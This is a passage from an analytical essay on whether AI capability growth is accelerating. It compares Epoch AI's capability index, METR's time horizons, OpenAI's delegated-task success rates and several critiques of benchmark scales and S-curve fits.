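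Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line, meaning steady progress. The second had two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and one for all other models. The third was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five curved upwards, meaning acceleration, which on the time horizon's logarithmic scale is a shrinking doubling time. They ranged from gentle curves to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

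A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, even when its extra bends only follow noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve only to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this through the rest of the record. The main measure was the typical error over the following six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance.

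The researchers also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held under all of them. One version filled in a value for every day between releases, because a company that releases small updates more often can otherwise appear to be progressing faster.

Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Across those three measures, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate.

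On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions, meaning that models kept improving but at a constant pace. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could be hard to detect.

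Predicting held-out data is a much stricter test than fitting a curve to all the data, but it can't completely remove hindsight. The researchers wrote their list of curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had arrived and done well. A forecaster in the spring of 2024 would have had little reason to include a separate curve for such models. The result is good evidence that the pace changed, but weaker evidence of which curve the next two years will follow.

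### Two growth rates from one index

Epoch AI has also published two similar-looking estimates of how fast the record ECI score rises, but they measure slightly different things.

For the earlier one, Epoch AI used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set a record. It fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet, and found that 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on the penalty used for the extra complexity.

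The later estimate, for which Epoch AI had scores into August 2026, divides models by type instead of by date:

| | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Where the record is divided | At the best-fitting date, April 2024 | Between non-reasoning and reasoning models |
| First record-setting models | December 2021 onwards | March 2023 onwards |
| Do the lines have to meet? | Yes | No |
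| Slower rate | 8 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Faster rate | 15 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Ratio | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Reasoning models started well ahead, so it matters whether the lines can separate. OpenAI's o1-mini entered the index at 136.6 in September 2024, when the best non-reasoning model was at 130.0. At 6 points a year, that gap is more than a year of progress. If the lines have to meet, the fit must treat a sudden jump as a period of faster growth, whereas the later method can separate the jump from the growth.

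Reasoning models may not explain the whole speed-up, judging by the scores behind the later estimate. Among non-reasoning models, the record barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5). It then rose by 11 points in a year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Non-reasoning models were by then improving nearly as fast as reasoning models, but their average was only 6 points a year because it includes the earlier flat year.

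That would also explain why the earlier analysis put the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Even the latest date in its 90% interval, 19 August 2024, is before their release. The evidence isn't conclusive, since GPT-4's score could plausibly be from 121 to 130, and if it was near 121 there was no flat year. Epoch AI itself notes that the division isn't clean. Companies were increasing reinforcement learning and inference budgets over the same months, so the data can't easily separate their effects.

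Growth on both the ECI and METR's time horizon became faster during 2024, but the date and size of the change differ. Growth on the ECI sped up by about 90% in April, while the same kind of analysis found a 40% speed-up in the time horizon in October.

Since then the record ECI score has risen at a nearly constant rate, by about 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and about 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The public index therefore supports one acceleration, around 2024, but shows no sign of a second by mid-2026.

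By a rough comparison, this pace is close to METR's. At five points to a doubling, 14 points a year is one doubling every 130 days, and METR found one every 131 days for models since 2023. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the five-point conversion came from comparing the two scales, but it does mean that the two measures have continued to rise roughly in step.

### How forecasts have fared

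Simple extrapolation has predicted the performance of later models reasonably well, though the forecasting record is short. If the trend were mostly noise, extending it would predict poorly.

In early 2025 Greenblatt saw fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Progress that fast could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level, it would have been about 1 hour 35 minutes, which is too low but much closer than eight hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

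In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March, that forecast looked too low.

Cotra, who worked at METR by March, did not take METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally but found the raw results more persuasive. METR's suite had 19 software tasks with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Even without a fitted curve, these February results suggest that AI models would probably not still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Outside the suite, AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the specifications were unusually precise. Cotra's new guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours.

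November's update allows a rough check of both forecasts. If "about a working week" means 40 hours, the best models had reached the top of Cotra's January range with a few weeks of the year left, but were far short of the March guess. At a doubling every 3.6 months, they would need nearly five months to go from 40 hours to 100. METR had changed its tasks by then, so neither forecast can be scored exactly, but the January forecast seems to have been too low and the March correction too high.

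These misses are large for anyone planning around a particular month, but small compared with the growth. METR's estimates rose roughly 40-fold, from about an hour in February 2025 to about a working week in November 2026, though the tasks again changed along the way.

### Whether the tests share a bias

METR's and Epoch AI's measures could still agree because they are wrong in the same way. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and Epoch AI itself says the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted. If training improves the skills that both sets of measures test, both will rise quickly whatever happens to other abilities. A third coding test wouldn't reveal the problem. Epoch AI's three measures also aren't fully independent, because all but the time horizon draw on Epoch AI's own benchmark data.

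WeirdML V2 strengthens this objection. It is a coding test, yet scores on it did not accelerate under conditions that companies had apparently not trained their models for. The speed-up may therefore be limited to certain ways of working, and may not even extend to all programming.

This objection does more damage to the claim that progress is accelerating than to the claim that models are improving. All four of Epoch AI's measures rose, including WeirdML V2. A model that finishes week-long software tasks because its developer trained it on software has still become better at software. A bias shared across the tests narrows what the trend describes, but the trend would be false only if training raised scores without improving the work that the tests are meant to represent.

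The natural way to settle this is to look at abilities that are hard to train for. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, collected as many examples as possible and argues that sceptics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. One example is LMCA, a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research with more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and a model's result depends on how closely its scores match the experts'. Models are still behind the experts, as they were on METR's philosophical task, but they have improved steadily for three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028.

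Some of Todd's other examples are weaker evidence. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd's links suggest that these scores come from different versions of the test, so part of the change may be due to the tasks. Progress on a test of research taste sped up around the start of 2026. In this test, models design experiments to improve another model, and better designs need less computing to reach a given result. People usually call research taste unverifiable, but this test measures it through a result that a computer can easily check. Readers' preference for AI-written fiction has also risen steadily, apart from one brief drop, but side-by-side preferences measure only one part of writing well.

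These examples make it unlikely that progress is confined to coding and maths. They don't show that it is equally fast elsewhere, and Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The examples also use different scales, so nobody can combine them into a doubling time to compare with METR's. LMCA's projected date of 2028 is the closest thing to a growth rate for judgment, and it is based on three years of scores from a single benchmark.

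## The case that progress on real work is slower than test scores imply

Benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that a program can grade, but people at work give AI whatever they need done. Since September 2026, OpenAI has published how often AI agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them. Some observers think figures like these should now replace forecasts that extrapolate from test scores.

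Naam, a futurist and novelist known for early predictions of cheap solar power, makes the fullest case that progress on real work is slower than test scores imply. Naam had already expressed scepticism about AI rapidly improving itself in an earlier essay, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), and the November essay adds numbers. Tests that a machine can mark favour clear-cut problems, and Naam argues that success on them is weak evidence of ability at messy work, even in computer science. Naam doesn't blame forecasters for relying on benchmarks when they had nothing better. Models also fell short of people on METR's judgment tasks, which is consistent with Naam's argument.

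Naam uses an 80% success threshold instead of the usual 50%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, similarly calls 50% a low bar and notes the lack of data at 95% or 99%. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its work is easy to check, but nobody would let it do anything important unsupervised.

### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) came out on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how many delegated tasks agents completed without human intervention:

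| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's September post, describes how the company made an earlier set of estimates. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It dropped tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI updated its method for November, so some of this may not apply to the newer figures.

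Excluding work with uncertain outcomes probably removes the vaguest tasks. If the November figures also exclude it, even this record of real work over-represents tasks with a checkable result.

The figures also combine very different jobs. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar report on OpenAI's data, treats the remaining 75% as failures, but some may have succeeded with help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

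OpenAI announced in that same September post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can fit that description and still fail most of the time on a day's work, because the announcement is about what agents can do, while the November figures measure how often they do it.

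Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) was more cautious. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Google also released data with the model, which Naam uses as a second measure of performance on real tasks.

### How Naam gets ratios of 33 and 41

Naam compares the time horizon at 80% success observed in a company's own work with the one projected from benchmarks. The projection converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizon that METR would be expected to find. For the models matched to each company's data, the projected horizon is 33 times the observed one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario is further from the observed horizons, with ratios of 111 and 114.

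Naam also projects a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026, whoever built it. That is 133 times OpenAI's observed horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies observed horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The matched projections must then be between 6 and 7 hours.

METR's own formula gives a result close to Naam's twelve minutes for OpenAI, even with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. A logistic curve through October's success rates of 46% and 35%, placed at the logarithmic midpoints of their task-length bands (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), has a slope β of 0.66. That is close to the 0.6 that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6. The curve puts the 50% horizon at 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. Naam's figure therefore isn't an artefact of an unusual method, but it depends heavily on the shape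 of the curve, because neither band contains tasks anywhere near 16 minutes long.

### Whether the observed horizon is too short

Critics have objected that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. Benchmark designers can remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system or to make a bad idea work. A person would fail at these too, and OpenAI's figures don't include a human success rate on the same requests.

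A few impossible tasks can do enormous damage to an 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 on tasks that can be done, and that some share of the requests it receives can't be:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 h | 1.6 h |
| 10% | 11 h | 30 min |
| 15% | 8.8 h | 9 min |
| 20% | 6.8 h | None |

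If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls tenfold even though the model's ability hasn't changed. If 20% are impossible, there is no 80% horizon, because the model can't reach 80% success even on the shortest tasks. Nobody has published the real share for OpenAI or Google, but it could account for much of a 33-fold gap even if it isn't large.

However, impossible tasks can't account for the gap at 50% success. If the working-week tasks that recent models finished in METR's November update mean a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that is 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's figures. If 15% of tasks were impossible, that would explain less than a factor of two.

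The human times are also uncertain. METR times people on many of its tasks, but OpenAI's bands rest on estimates, as do large-scale studies of agent use. For example, Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Random errors in such estimates put some long tasks among the short ones and vice versa. This makes success appear to fall more gradually as tasks get longer, which shortens the 80% horizon.

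A consistent error in the time estimates could make the observed horizon too short or too long. It would be too short if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code well, because METR's times assume a newcomer, who might need a full day for a task that takes the researcher three hours. It would be too long if the classifier overestimates how long routine jobs take. A threefold or fivefold error is plausible, but an 18-fold error is much less so.

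### Whether the projection is too long

Naam's projected horizons are themselves reconstructions. The figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success comes from converting scores on one index into the units of another, not from a METR measurement, and METR had few tasks at that level to check it against.

METR's November result suggests that this conversion gives figures that are too high for the best models. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, but METR found a 50% horizon of about one working week. With the same slope, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times. The ratio of 33 is more consistent with METR's result, because its projection of 6 to 7 hours lies between the 4 hours implied by a slope of 0.6 and the 10 hours implied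 by a slope of 1.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, because they compare the best model anywhere with work done at companies that may not have had it. It doesn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which use matched models.

Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Its nearest equivalent is an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A task could therefore count as led by Claude at Anthropic and as an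 assisted success at OpenAI, so we can't use the two figures to tell which company's agents work better.

### A gap in level or a gap in growth

Agents' time horizon on real work is probably still 20 or 30 times shorter than on benchmarks, so "a working week" on METR's chart is poor grounds for expecting an agent to take over a colleague's week. But the gap needn't mean slower growth, since a constant factor of 33 would leave the doubling time unchanged. Thirty-three is about five doublings, so at METR's rate of one every 4.3 months, agents would reach today's benchmark horizon on real work in about 22 months. That is close to Todd's view that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify.

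Impossible tasks behave this way as long as their share and the slope of the curve stay constant. Their presence is a good objection to Naam's claim about today's level, but not to a claim about growth.

Naam makes that claim too. OpenAI's 80% horizon, the essay argues, grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict, so the gap is widening. OpenAI's two bands allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. Drawing one curve through the March results and another through the October results gives:

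| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 h | 5.7 h | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2.2 h | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

At 80% success, growth is very slow, as Naam says. At 50% it is a little slower than METR's recent estimates, and at 35% it roughly matches them. Agents improved a great deal on long tasks, but the curve implies they barely improved on short ones.

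The 80% row is very fragile, though. If October's success rate in the four-to-eight-hour band had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time under 8 months, while the 50% row would hardly have changed. A worse result on long tasks would have made the trend look better because a steeper curve implies higher success on short tasks, which these two bands don't cover. More data on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would make the 80% trend much more reliable.

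Even the better-supported 50% trend mixes changes in the models with changes in what people ask of them. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Its September post reported notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the task agents do best. If researchers delegated only monitoring, at 79% success, and inference code, at 25%, an increase in monitoring from a tenth of the tasks to half would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

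People also delegate harder tasks as models improve, so success rates on real work can understate progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task estimated to take a human more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Comparing tasks within a fixed band of human time removes much of this effect, but not all of it, because a three-hour task in October may be vaguer or more awkward than one in March. In the extreme case, if researchers kept raising the difficulty until agents failed about as often as before, the success rate would stay flat even while agents improved rapidly.

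These two effects could cancel out, or either could dominate. OpenAI's success rates therefore can't show whether growth on real work is slower than growth on benchmarks or equally fast.

Measures of research output also give sceptics some support. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in a comment on the forum LessWrong (*Grendel1209's Shortform*) that use of coding agents at OpenAI had grown about 900% since July while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. But experiments need computing power as well as code, so a shortage of chips could limit their number however good the agents became. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues more broadly that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. If research follows the same course, agents could take over most individual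 tasks while the work that connects those tasks still depends on people.

That would limit what better models achieve, but it doesn't show how fast the models themselves are improving. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical prediction, underestimated it most. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Naam could be right about *AI 2027* on real research tasks even if most forecasters have underestimated AI progress in general.

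### Accepted code and consistent answers

Researchers can avoid the problem of changing requests by keeping a benchmark's tasks but judging the results by the standard of real work. METR did this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench takes faults from real open-source software projects and counts a repair as successful if it passes the project's automated tests. METR asked four maintainers of such projects to review 296 AI-written repairs as they would review a colleague's contribution. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written repairs that the projects had accepted.

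Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to the reviewers' comments, so some rejected repairs may have needed only small changes. The study is still good evidence of a gap in level, and it is more direct evidence than Naam's because both sides of the comparison use the same tasks.

METR's evidence on growth is weaker. The share of repairs that maintainers would accept rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, a result METR considers only suggestive. Part of that difference could come from measuring growth in percentage points. If maintainers always accepted half of the passing repairs, a rise from 40% to 60% in the test score would mean a rise from 20% to 30% in accepted work. The accepted share would grow by half as many points even though the relationship between tests and real work hadn't changed.

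Real work also demands consistency, which a score from a single try doesn't measure. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. The lower figure is more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised through a long job.

Requiring five right answers in a row lowers a model's score but needn't slow the score's growth. If models improved from 90% to 97% on single tries, their chance of getting five in a row would rise from 59% to 86%, a gain of 27 percentage points instead of 7.

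## Whether the units of the scale and the fitted curve can be trusted

The 7-point gain on single answers and the 27-point gain on runs of five are both correct, but an analyst can't treat both as the size of the improvement. Measuring a growth rate requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of ability. No benchmark is guaranteed to have such a scale, and some critics consider this a flaw in the vertical axis of nearly every chart of AI progress.

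### What one step on the scale is worth

Benchmark scores are safer for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them. A thermometer has what statisticians call an interval scale, on which going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Points on a benchmark may not be equal in this way. If one model gets 60% on a maths test and another gets 40%, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody can say how much better without knowing what the extra questions required. If 30 of the test's 100 questions depend on one technique, a model that learns the technique gains 30 points at once. The chart then shows a breakthrough, but its size depends on how many of those questions were chosen for the test.

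The choice of unit can even decide whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down. In this invented example, five models come out a year apart, and METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 gives their success rates on one-hour tasks:

| Year | Time horizon | Hours gained | Doublings gained | Success on one-hour tasks | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 min | | | 30% | |
| 2 | 1 h | 0.75 | 2 | 50% | 20 |
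| 3 | 4 h | 3 | 2 | 70% | 20 |
| 4 | 16 h | 12 | 2 | 84% | 14 |
| 5 | 64 h | 48 | 2 | 92% | 8 |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, is steady when measured in doublings, and slows when measured in percentage points. More data wouldn't settle which description is right, because all three describe the same models accurately.

Hours give strange results if taken literally as a scale of ability. The update from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same update was about one and a quarter doublings, which is much easier to believe.

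There is also reason to expect doublings to work better, because the time a problem takes someone tends to multiply as the problem gets harder for them. A sum that a ten-year-old does in a minute might take a younger child ten minutes, and a university exam question might take either of them years of study. People's working times also tend to differ by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes. Alexander Barry of METR compared repeated human attempts at the same tasks and found that a model with multiplicative differences fitted reasonably well. If difficulty works this way, exponential growth in the time horizon corresponds to roughly steady growth in ability.

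Hours still matter to employers, who pay for work by the hour and may care more about how much labour an AI can replace than about how clever it is. But METR's Thomas Kwa warns in a January 2026 note on the limits of the time horizon that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

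The problem also affects the Epoch Capabilities Index. The ratio of two growth rates on that index is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of ability across the whole scale. If a point in the 140s represents half as much ability as a point in the 120s, a doubling of the measured pace between those ranges is no acceleration. Epoch AI gets the spacing by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve that differs only in position and steepness. Another shape would leave most models in the same order but change the gaps between them, and Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace depends on those gaps.

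### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that they allowed to level off but not fall. They fitted one curve to all the models. In a fuller version, they also let each task be easier or harder for AI than the curve predicted from its length.

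Tasks' difficulty for AI rose with their length in nearly a straight line over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, so they look equally large on METR's chart. The first increase is much easier to achieve, because 3-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI.

To check that the spline wasn't just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the 79 task families and predicted the missing results. Both of their statistical models did better than a logistic curve on all twelve measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest AI models, so the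 flat stretch affects the earlier part of the trend much more than the latest estimates.

The flat stretch could still have distorted that history. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. The best models therefore crossed the flat stretch at about the time growth seemed to speed up, and a suspicious reader might think growth sped up because that stretch was easy to cross.

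Nguyen and Fithian's results count against that explanation. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability from its results on tasks of every length, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. If the horizons were spread evenly over eight doublings, roughly from 4 minutes to 16 hours, the typical mismatch would be about 11%. The match was less close for their own improved time horizons.

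METR's straight-line assumption explains this odd result. Because METR fits one simple curve to all of a model's results, a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on the model's position on the chart. The spacing between models therefore reflects their ability on the test well, but the labels in minutes are unreliable in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and a speed-up in METR's published figures would also appear in the models' estimated abilities.

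Their measure of ability also has a meaningful unit, because a step of a given size multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. With a slope of 0.6, one doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.5, raising a 50% chance to 60% and a 90% chance to 93%. For the unit to have this meaning, all models must share one slope, but METR fits a separate slope to each. Barry found that a shared slope predicted unseen results better, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this.

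That is probably as close to an interval scale as test results can get, but it measures the odds of passing METR's tasks. To use it as a scale of software engineering ability, an analyst still has to assume that ability rises evenly with those odds. No one knows, either, whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, where METR's suite ended. Another flat stretch there could take the time horizon from a week to a month with little change in ability, and a steep stretch could slow the horizon's growth even while models improved quickly.

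### An exponential or an S-curve

An exponential trend can later level off. Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first, then slows towards a ceiling after an inflection point halfway up. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's time horizons and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still says the goal is to expose the fragility of existing forecasts, not to offer a rigorous one.

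Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), by minimising the squared error in the time horizon itself. The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They admit that this comparison isn't fair, because METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon and the S-curve has an extra parameter.

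The choice of scale is decisive here too. A 20% error is 32 minutes on a horizon of 160 minutes, but less than a minute on a horizon of 4 minutes. The fit squares each error, so the larger one counts 1,600 times as much. A few models from 2025 therefore determine almost the whole shape of this S-curve. On METR's logarithmic scale, a 20% error counts the same for every model.

Later measurements rule out the simple S-curve. At its inflection, an S-curve has reached half its final height. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing close to that point has to level off below about 4 hours 34 minutes. Seven weeks before the preprint's date, METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks. Its interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so that estimate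 alone couldn't rule out the curve. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and in May METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR had changed its tasks by then, and GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new ones, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion takes it only to about 7 hours, well below both later estimates.

Ge and colleagues' other model is more plausible. It multiplies an S-curve for the base model by a reasoning term, which has its own S-curve and applies only to models trained to reason before they answer. When progress from one technology slows, another can provide new gains, and the combined growth may look exponential as long as breakthroughs keep arriving. Their fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The model's forecast is close to METR's exponential until about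 July 2026 and then flattens.

Extending the seven-month trend from GPT-5 gives about 7 hours for July 2026. METR's estimates had passed that by February, so both the S-curve model and the competing exponential were too low. The S-curve model allows less than a fourfold rise after June 2026, to a ceiling below 28 hours, because both of its S-curves were at least halfway up by then. Faisal gives about a working week, or 40 hours, for the best models in METR's November update. The tasks had changed again, which might account for part of the excess, but Kinniment and colleagues found no levelling off on the new tasks either.

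Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of their model, in which several evenly spaced S-curves multiply together. Growth is fastest before the first inflection, weakens as each curve levels off and ends after the last one has. The growth rate in this version can never rise, because the logarithm of every S-curve bends downwards. Growth did speed up in 2024, so the simplified version leaves out something important, probably that reasoning began contributing late, which their fitted model allows for.

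METR gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve: it has seen no sign of the exponential slowing down, and the left side of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The resemblance follows from the formula. If h is the time horizon and K is its ceiling, then

S-curve / exponential = 1 − h/K

A model at a tenth of the ceiling is only 10% below the exponential. With a ceiling of 100 hours and an initial doubling time of 4 months, the two curves separate like this:

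| Time | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months before the inflection | 6.3 h | 5.9 h |
| 8 months before | 25 h | 20 h |
| At the inflection | 100 h | 50 h |
| 8 months after | 400 h | 80 h |

METR's estimates have usually had an error of about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. It would therefore be hard to tell the curves apart before the inflection from a single measurement. Measurements of several models would help, but forecasters need the answer before the inflection, when the curves differ by a few per cent.

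METR's argument is an equally good reason to distrust the ceiling that Ge and colleagues found and not to treat a straight line on METR's chart as proof that there is no ceiling. The data so far rule out only low ceilings, because if growth were going to level off at 1,000 hours, a model at 40 hours would be only 4% below the exponential.

Any departure from a straight line is toward faster growth, which both suites show in later years. The long-run fit became slightly less linear when METR (2026) moved to the larger suite in January. The two suites are not independent, however. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, found that 155 of the older suite's 170 tasks also appear in the newer one.

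### Error near the top of the scale

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, the best models' scores bunch together near 100%. Lee explains that saturation has the opposite effect on METR's test. To set an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and when it passes many of the hardest ones, the estimate can vary enormously. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the January suite as nearly saturated.

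The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but no task in the suite was longer than about 30, so the part of the interval above that comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the longest tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. For Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours, because just five tasks were that long.

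With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis matter. METR's March 2026 correction, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%, fixed a mistake in a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often use such penalties to stop a curve from following noise, but this one was strong enough to flatten every model's curve. A flattened curve pivots around the middle of the data, which moves a weak model's 50% point towards shorter tasks and a strong model's towards longer ones. The mistake therefore made old models' horizons too short and new models' too long, which made growth look faster.

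The logistic curve still has a stranger weakness, in that better results on very short tasks can lower a model's headline score, the 50% horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the whole curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

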